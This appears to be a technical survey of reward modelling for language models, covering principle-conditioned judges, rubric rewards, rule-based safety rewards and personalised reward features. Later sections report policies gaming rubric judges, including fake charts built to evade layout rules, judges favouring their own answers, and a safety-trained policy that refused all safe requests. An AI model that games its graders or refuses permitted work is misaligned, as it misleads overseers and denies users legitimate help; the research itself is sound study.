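Even the fine-tuned classifier failed to follow some instructions. The researchers took users' choices from Chatbot Arena and added a criterion that bad answers should be rated higher. Without the criterion, the classifier agreed with users 77% of the time. If it had followed the criterion fully, agreement would have fallen to about 23%, but it fell only to 52%. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 39%, but also fell well short of following the criterion fully.

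Stating the criterion removes one of two sources of error. Let $\Delta$ be the true lead of one answer over another, let $c$ be the criterion that applies, and let $\hat c$ be the one the model assumes. Hats mark the model's estimates. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the model's error when it is given the right criterion, and the second is the error added by using the wrong one. Suppose the true lead is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 under the right criterion and −1 under the wrong one. The terms are then 0.5 and 2.5. A developer can remove the second term by stating the criterion, provided the model uses it.

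### How RewardAnything judges a list of answers

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define the task as learning a function $S(P,Q,X)$ that scores an answer $X$ to a prompt $Q$ under a principle $P$, whereas an ordinary classifier takes only $Q$ and $X$. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing.

RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B. It reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, reasons in writing, then gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Judging the list at once saves computation, since comparing ten answers in pairs would take 45 judgments.

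In one of the paper's examples, the principle calls for gentle teasing and the prompt is "What is the perfect strategy for stealing a Playstation?" RewardAnything gives 5 to a playful answer that mentions a distraction and a disguise but then discourages theft, and 4 to one that jokes and suggests legal alternatives. It gives 2 to an answer that opens playfully and then lists tools, although its reasoning describes that answer as encouraging theft, and 1 to a serious refusal. Its final ranking contradicts these scores by putting the refusal above the list of tools. A policy trained on the scores would learn to prefer the list of tools to the refusal.

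For the training data, ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers. To combine these rankings into a label, an algorithm searched for the longest sequence in any one judge's ranking that enough of the judges supported, for example three of the four, and put the remaining answers at the end. If one judge ranked four answers A, B, C, D and the others disagreed only about B, the final order would be A, C, D, B. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, and no human checked them.

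Yu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, sampling several judgments of each list. The reward for a judgment is

$$r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part rewards complete, readable output whose scores match its ranking. The accuracy part compares the judgment with the label and penalises a swapped pair more when the gap between their true scores is larger. If three answers deserve 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a worse error than swapping the last two. The accuracy part also gives partial credit for scores that are nearly right.

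### RABench

The researchers tested the model on RABench, which combines the 50 unused principles with prompts from RewardBench. The same procedure produced the labels, but two people also checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

The two annotators gave the same verdict 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, because both annotators accepted most of the rankings. They were also reviewing finished rankings rather than making their own, so the check probably removed clear mistakes but left debatable orderings in place.

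| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Helped to write the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (classifier) | 63.0 | No |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (classifier) | 64.8 | No |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (classifier) | 71.4 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 71.3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | Yes |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | Yes |

RewardAnything did almost as well as GPT-4.1, a much more expensive model, on principles it had not trained on. But GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that decided the correct answers, and RewardAnything was trained on labels from the same four. The result shows that a small model can learn to reproduce those judges' rankings, but it is weaker evidence that people would agree with the rankings.

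The same researchers wrote the held-out principles and the training principles, using the same five categories, so a test principle about tone resembles some in the training set. RABench therefore tests generalisation to new wording and new combinations of familiar qualities. It provides little evidence of generalisation to kinds of criteria that the 150 training principles don't cover.

### Whether the classifiers knew the principle

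Yu and colleagues do not say whether the three classifiers received the principle on RABench. They did give it to the other reward models in a separate test on RM-Bench, and they describe one shared set of instructions for all the generative models. If the classifiers received only the prompt and the answer, their low scores reflect missing information and do not measure how well they can follow a principle.

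An ablation, in which the researchers remove one part of the method and measure the effect, gives a useful reference point:

| Version of RewardAnything | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.9 |
| No reward for format | 78.5 |
| Accuracy reward for exact matches only | 78.2 |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
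| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |

A model that was never given a principle was still right on 67.4% of pairs. RABench has no built-in reversals, and its answers, all meant to follow the principle, come from language models of very different ability. The strongest models' answers will often be better in general and more faithful to the principle, so general quality predicts much of the ranking. This explains how a classifier could reach 71.4% without using any principle. FsfairX's accuracy was highest on safety prompts, at 82.6%, and much lower on code, at 64.3%.

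The gain from 67.4% to 81.9% is the best measure of what principles added, since both versions used the same base model and training method. The comparison with the three classifiers is much less informative, because none of them had been trained to use principles and the test left out the natural competitor, a classifier trained on reversed preferences like the one by Pitis and colleagues.

Some of the gain over the untrained base model may also come from better-formed output. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and with no ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. For FsfairX the formula gives 0.43, which matches the reported value. For untrained Qwen3-8B it also gives 0.43, but the reported τ is 0.53, which would correspond to 76.5% accuracy. Ties or incomplete rankings probably lowered the base model's accuracy somewhat. If so, the base model was a better judge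 than FsfairX, and training improved its judgment by less than the 10.6 points in the table.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example judgments, left the model 9 points worse than before training. Yu and colleagues say this approach resembles SALMON, but it does so only loosely. SALMON trained a scoring layer on preference pairs, and the classifier that Pitis and colleagues trained that way improved a great deal. The result is better evidence about copying written judgments, which also did little for the judges that Mahan and colleagues trained.

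### Telling a reward model to ignore style

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct content to attractive style. The same language model writes both answers to a prompt, with a subtle error in the rejected one. Each answer comes in plainer and more elaborate versions. The hard part of the benchmark pairs a concise correct answer with a detailed, well-formatted wrong one.

Yu and colleagues gave every reward model a principle that put accuracy above length and presentation. On the hard part, RewardAnything scored 84.4% and the Skywork classifier 52.6%. Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's base model, scored 74.4% before that training, so it accounted for 22 of the 32 points between RewardAnything and Skywork.

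The published scores are also slightly too high. RM-Bench weights its four subjects equally, but the RewardAnything paper averaged over all examples, nearly three-quarters of which are about mathematics or safety, the model's two best subjects. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the model independently and corrected its overall score from 86.4% to 83.1% and its hard score from 84.4% to 81.5%. This puts RewardAnything just behind a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model overall (83.9%), though it stays ahead on the hard part. The scores reported for the Skywork classifier and Qwen3-8B appear to use the same wrong average, so the gaps between these two models and RewardAnything should change less.

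A classifier can also get this result without a principle. The later Skywork classifier, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 86.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench. The benchmark's criterion is always correctness, which a classifier can learn from better data. The advantage of a principle is that a developer can change it quickly.

The wording of the principle affected the result. With "Focus solely on correctness; length and other factors should be completely ignored", RewardAnything scored 82.5% on the hard part. It did much worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. A principle that asked for accurate and detailed answers did worse than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred", while adding rules for resolving conflicts raised the score. Yu and colleagues sensibly conclude that a principle should state its priorities, but some of the lower scores may come from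 following the principle as written. If length and correctness count equally, there is a reason not to clearly prefer a short answer even when it is the only correct one, and RM-Bench counts failing to prefer it as an error.

### Training a policy with one new principle

A more practical test is whether RewardAnything can train a policy to follow a new principle. Yu and colleagues wrote a principle that required refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and, when refusing, being gentle and offering an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 safety prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward, without collecting preferences or retraining the reward model. For comparison, they trained a second policy in the same way with a Skywork classifier.

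XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer of the safe prompts than the original model or the Skywork-trained policy. It still refused most of the unsafe ones, but more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also judged its answers better than the other two models' on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

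This is the paper's most direct evidence that someone can adjust a policy by writing a sentence or two. But it comes from one run with one principle, and GPT-4.1, which judged the quality of the answers, had helped to label RewardAnything's training data. The comparison also favours RewardAnything because the principle describes exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted, while a classifier trained on general preferences would not necessarily reward a gentle refusal.

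### A test with human labels

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested RewardAnything on human labels. Their benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs of answers in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not. The seven principles cover clarity, accuracy, relevance, repetition, use of the right language, essential information and the prompt's requirements.

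They also trained a reward model of their own, which predicts "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A 90% chance of "Yes" gives a score of about 2.2. The model generates one token per answer, so a judgment takes less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than ten seconds for models that reason before answering.

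| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no scorer, given the principle | 70 | 91.6 |
| Bradley-Terry classifier, no principle | 70 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no judge with written reasoning | 32 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything | 8 | 73.5 |
| R3 | 14 | 67.2 |

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a rival to RewardAnything, also judges by whatever rubric it is given. Both did far worse than a classifier that was not given the principle it was supposed to apply.

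Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The classifier is much larger, and it learned from different examples in the same collection of human annotations as the test. Models that compare two answers also had to pick the better one in both orders. On JudgeBench, a test of correctness on difficult tasks, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but only 62.6% in both orders. The rule therefore lowered its score there by about 8 points, compared with the average of the two orders. Adding a similar amount to its PrincipleBench score would bring RewardAnything to about 82%, still well below the classifier.

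The classifier's 89.5% also shows that scores on PrincipleBench depend little on the principle. Nearly everyone wants answers to be accurate, clear and free of repetition, so a model that judges general quality will usually pick the right one. Knowing the principle added only 2 points. The benchmark is good evidence that RewardAnything judges some ordinary qualities less reliably than people do, especially accuracy (61.7%) and relevance (62.7%), but it cannot show which model would do better if a developer asked for something unusual.

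A model can also use a principle in ways one would not predict from its wording. Wang and colleagues gave their models the principle "ethical compliance" for the reasoning questions in JudgeBench. It has no obvious connection with logic puzzles, and they do not explain the choice. If they chose it because it gave the best score, it was working more as a tuned setting than as an instruction.

### Preferences that people cannot put into words

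A written criterion helps only if someone can state it, and people often leave out something that matters. Ziegler and colleagues' instructions to labelers, for example, never mentioned copying. Sun and colleagues wrote their principle against self-praise only after seeing policies praise themselves. *AdaPRA* (2026), a successor that judges the work of data-science agents, takes its rubrics as input, as RewardAnything does, but can also revise them. Other systems have the reward model write the criteria itself, and *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (2026) has the judge write them before it sees any answers.

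People who judge the same answer also tend to give different reasons. To train their yes-or-no scorer, Wang and colleagues extracted 1.2 million principles from written feedback by more than 7,000 annotators. They kept a principle only if every annotator of the same answer had mentioned something close to it, which left about 100,000. The filter was deliberately strict, so it discarded some reasons that people did share. Still, the principle one person writes down may not be the one another person had in mind when choosing the same answer.

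Pitis and colleagues tried to recover unstated criteria from real choices in Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 guessed a criterion from the prompt and the two answers, their classifier's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen and wrote a criterion to explain the choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. So a single sentence can hold enough information to predict most choices, but it is hard to guess that sentence in advance. The 90.9% is probably inflated, because GPT-4 may have described the winning answer instead of the user's reason for picking it.

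A user who cannot describe a preference may still be able to show it by choosing. In a further experiment, GPT-4 Turbo made choices as five simulated users, each defined by a written profile. It then read some of each user's choices and wrote a new profile, which the classifier used to predict other choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32 and 80.3% with the original profile. But because the simulated users were defined in writing, the experiment tested only preferences that words can describe. A profile written by a model might capture much less of what someone wants if they recognise good prose but cannot say what makes it good.

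## Letting the model write its own criteria, and scoring with rubrics

When nobody states a criterion, a reward model can try to infer one from the request. DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025), a generative reward model built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes a few principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

Writing principles does not help automatically. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o judged no better with principles it had written itself, but it improved when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. They therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, to write useful ones. Training had two stages:

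1. In rejective fine-tuning, the model judges each training example several times and learns to imitate its correct judgments. The researchers throw out judgments that contradict the dataset's label, along with examples that the model always gets right. They also collect some judgments after telling the model which answer is best.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model earns +1 if its scores put the best answer first and −1 if they don't.

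Both stages check the verdict but not the principles. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls it a misconception that a model rewarded for correct verdicts will also learn which qualities make an answer better.

A single judgment gives coarse scores, and ties are common. DeepSeek-GRM therefore judges the same answers up to 32 times, writing new principles each time, and adds up the scores. A second model, a classifier called the meta reward model, estimates whether each judgment is sound, and only the judgments it rates highest count towards the total.

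DeepSeek also trained a Bradley-Terry classifier from the same base model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

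The classifier scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on both PPE tests, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 judgments. PPE Preference is the only test here made up of ordinary people's choices. DeepSeek-GRM's largest lead was on RMB, which GPT-4 labelled. Removing the principles lowered the average for a single judgment modestly, from 69.9 to 67.5. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier trained on 26 million pairs later beat every score in the table.

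### Two users, one prompt

Principles inferred from the prompt cannot distinguish between two users who send the same prompt. Suppose the model writes principle $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$ and then gives answer $y$ the score $s(x,y,c)$. Its average score over many judgments is

$$S(x,y) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, s(x,y,c)$$

The sum covers all the principles the model might write, so the result depends only on the prompt and the answer, as a classifier's score does. The 50% limit on opposed preferences therefore still applies. (The model also sees the other answers when it writes its principles, but these are the same for both users.)

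Suppose a model is comparing a short answer, A, with a long one, B. In 60% of its judgments it writes a principle about brevity and gives A 8 points and B 5. In the other 40% it writes one about thoroughness and gives A 4 points and B 9. The averages are 6.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so B wins although A scored higher in most judgments. More judgments would make this result more stable, but a user who wants brevity would still get the wrong ranking.

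DeepSeek's benchmarks have one right ranking per prompt, so they could not reveal this problem. In the closest measurement, by Pitis and colleagues, their classifier improved by less than 1 point at predicting Chatbot Arena choices when GPT-4 guessed the criterion from the prompt and the answers.

### When the guidelines change

A developer often knows exactly what it wants, at least on safety, but its requirements change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI. Human comparisons "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve" because models become more capable or users behave differently. Developers then often have to relabel the data or collect more.

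Their alternative breaks the guidelines into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. If criticising the user has a weight of −2 and the grader is 90% sure that an answer does so, the answer loses 1.8 points.

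To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write good and bad answers to each prompt, and ranked these answers by the rules. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, they minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. Each type of response has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. If the guidelines change, a developer can rewrite the rules and refit the weights, but the policy needs further training before its behaviour changes.

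The researchers trained three policies and judged their answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Source of the safety reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human comparisons made the policy too cautious, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. An earlier version of the policy had refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had included too few refusals as examples of bad answers to safe requests, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The annotators had detailed instructions, but the reward model had to learn these from comparisons and lost some of the detail.

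Mu and colleagues also added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had made its policy refuse too often. This reduced the excessive refusals by 10% and made the answers safer. They adjusted only the weights of the rules and left the outdated reward model unchanged.

The method still needs some human labels. The researchers labelled 518 answers to refine the grader's instructions, and a new proposition would need similar checks. The method also needs a capable grader, since accuracy on the propositions was 94% with the largest model and 44% with the smallest. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where explicit rules are harder to define.

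### A rubric for each prompt

OpenAI's rules applied to broad types of request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead used a separate rubric for each prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and another model judged whether each answer met each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

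$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Here is an invented rubric with these weights for the question "How do I treat a mild burn?"

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
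| Explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does not recommend butter | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why cooling helps | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The ranking is B, A, C. Now suppose the developer wants short answers and replaces the last criterion with an essential one, "Uses at most 50 words", which A and C meet. The total weight rises from 2.9 to 3.6, and the scores become 0.81 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.75 for C. The new ranking is A, C, B, and the judge needed no retraining. But C, which recommends putting butter on a burn, now beats B, which gives sound advice at greater length. In a weighted sum, brevity can offset a dangerous error, so changing one criterion can have unintended effects.

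Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed sums brittle and got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The next table shows results for this single-rating version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the judge saw during training, besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
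|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone helped the judge about as much as a reference answer did, which is good evidence that spelling out criteria improves judging. Access to the right answer added another 4 points. In the main experiments, one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt.

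None of these policies was trained with a classifier reward model, so the results do not show that rubrics work better than one. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its grading errors. However, rubric training also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms, which lenient grading can't explain.

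### What laboratories report using

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (late 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. Rubrics are useful even for problems with an answer key, because they can also grade the reasoning. One study covered in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) found that combining verifiable and rubric-graded rewards worked better than using either alone.

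NVIDIA's reports show a shift from classifiers to generative reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry classifier, but its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a 235-billion-parameter generative model that compares every pair of answers to a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies such models by claiming that they generalise better than classifiers and so reduce reward hacking. That claim is stronger than the evidence, since *Think Twice* found no consistent advantage across published models.

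*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and replaces scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations, but the description of the method includes no measurements of either benefit.

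Other developers combine methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Its developers found outcome reward models efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, and generative ones more robust but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares ordinary answers with a fixed reference and uses rubrics for research reports. The compute required is a common concern, and *AgentOmnia* (2026) identifies generative judging as one of the main limits on training speed.

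Classifiers are still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its model against a Skywork classifier, with a penalty for length, but warns that the classifier's scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

### Meeting the rubric without improving the answer

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions to raise its score without helping the user. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both kinds of exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

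Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly met criteria, according to the policy's judge, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, though part of the rise may mean only that genuine improvements were running out. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

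The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and accepted something related in place of what the rubric required. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from them.

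The researchers found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They had the policy write answers using the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubrics reward, the two probabilities move closer together. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

To test for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. Model judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

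The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The policy's answers grew longer and contained more false claims, so rubrics can encourage long answers, as classifiers do, though for a different reason. The evidence is correlational and comes from one run per setting, with language models as the only judges of overall quality. The policy's HealthBench score kept rising throughout training, so a rubric-based benchmark can miss the decline.

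Developers can add criteria as they discover problems. *CogEvol* (2026), on generating lesson slides, describes five versions of a set of layout rules, each correcting something the policy had learned to exploit. When the policy made fake charts out of styled text to avoid the rules for real charts, the developers added a penalty for fake charts. *AMARIS* (2026) automates such revisions during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step to vary the rubric.

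Rubrics can also stay fixed, as in *RankBuffer* (2026), where a language model writes three to five criteria per prompt before training. A policy that writes its own rubric could choose criteria that are trivial to meet, so *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also scores each answer against a rubric that the policy did not write.

### The judge's own leanings

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, but the judge may still apply it unevenly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this by planting known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy begins to exploit one. That point is hard to detect when several unknown biases overlap.

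One natural bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured it with criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was known. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

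Changing the rubric may not do much to stop judge models from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how eight judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. All eight favoured their own, and seven still did without a rubric. Hiding the models' names would not solve the problem either, because revealing them slightly reduced the bias.

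These results raise the question of whether biased scoring harms training in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the policy judges its own answers. If it overrated them all equally, DeepSeek's GRPO training would not suffer, since scores of 6, 7 and 8 have the same effect as 7, 8 and 9. Uneven errors would do more harm. For example, a model that has learned a false claim may include it in some of its answers and then, as the judge, score those answers higher for it.

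## Fitting a new person's weights from a few choices

A rubric scores an answer by adding up weighted criteria, and someone has to write the criteria and choose the weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward-feature model that learns both from people's choices instead. It learns one shared set of criteria from many raters and gives each person their own weights. A new user only has to choose between some pairs of answers, without describing their preferences.

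### Shared features and personal weights

An ordinary classifier has one output. A reward-feature model has $d$ outputs, called reward features, which form a list $\phi(x,y)$. Each person $h$ has a list of $d$ weights, $w_h$, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), w_h\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance that this person prefers one answer to another:

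$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid h) = \sigma\big(\langle \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2),\, w_h\rangle\big)$$

Two people who send the same prompt can now get opposite rankings, because the weights specify whose preference applies.

Learning has two stages:

1. The model trains on comparisons from many raters, each labelled with an anonymous rater ID. Gradient descent adjusts the features and every rater's weights together. Nobody names the features in advance.
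2. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights.

The second stage is small because the frozen features reduce each comparison to $d$ numbers, $\Delta_i$, which are the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The weights that predict the choices from these numbers can be found by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

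Two other papers proposed almost the same model at about the same time: *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

### Four choices by a new person

Suppose the model has learned two features, brevity and detail, and a new person makes four choices. Each difference below is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

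| The answer the person chose | Brevity difference | Detail difference | Chance the fitted model gives this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter, less detailed | +2 | −1 | 83% |
| Shorter, less detailed | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| Same length, more detailed | 0 | +1 | 55% |
| Shorter and more detailed | +1 | +1 | 75% |

Weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for detail would rank all four pairs correctly, and doubling them would lower the loss further. With so few choices, the weights could therefore grow without limit. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by penalising large weights, and a simple version of their loss is

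$$-\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log \sigma\big(\langle w, \Delta_i\rangle\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

At the minimum, each weight equals the sum of its feature differences, each multiplied by the probability that the model still gives to the opposite choice:

$$w_{\text{brevity}} = 2(0.166) + 0.330 + 0.248 \approx 0.91$$

$$w_{\text{detail}} = -0.166 - 0.330 + 0.450 + 0.248 \approx 0.20$$

This person likes both qualities but cares more about brevity. If a short answer A scores 2 points higher than a long answer B on brevity and 2 points lower on detail, A's weighted total is 1.42 higher, and the model gives it about an 80% chance of being preferred. Someone who had made the four opposite choices would get weights of −0.91 and −0.20, and with the same features the model would give A about a 20% chance.

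Suppose two answers are equally long and equally detailed, but one is warm and the other formal. Both feature differences are zero, so the lead is zero whatever the weights are, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. More choices between such answers would not help, because each would add zero to both sums above. If the warm answers this person chose also happened to be shorter, the fitted weights would favour short answers, and the model would then score a long, warm answer too low.

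### The number of raters as a limit

The features therefore have to cover the ways in which future users will differ, and that depends on how many people supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a given model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. With $m$ raters who make $n$ choices each, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

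$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The loss here runs from 0 to 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much it varies between one person's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much its average varies from person to person. Collecting more choices from each rater shrinks only the first. Here are some values of the bound for invented variances of 0.04 and 0.01, with $\delta = 0.05$:

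| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Collecting a hundred times as many choices from the same 50 people hardly lowers the bound, while spreading the original 1,000 choices over 200 people more than halves it. By this measure, InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors were a small sample, however many answers they ranked. The bound is lowest with one choice per rater, but a reward-feature model needs several, because a single choice is little evidence of which features that person likes.

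A second theorem shows that a model with personal weights may need more data than an ordinary classifier to reach the same accuracy, because it can represent more rankings. If everyone agreed, personal weights would bring no benefit to offset the need for extra data.

### Experiments with simulated people

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. A program measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each property and always chose the answer with the higher total. The researchers built their model on a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma and trained it on pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, using the choices of 60 simulated raters. The model learned 32 features without seeing the 13 properties. The table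 shows its accuracy for 500 new raters.

| Choices by the new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

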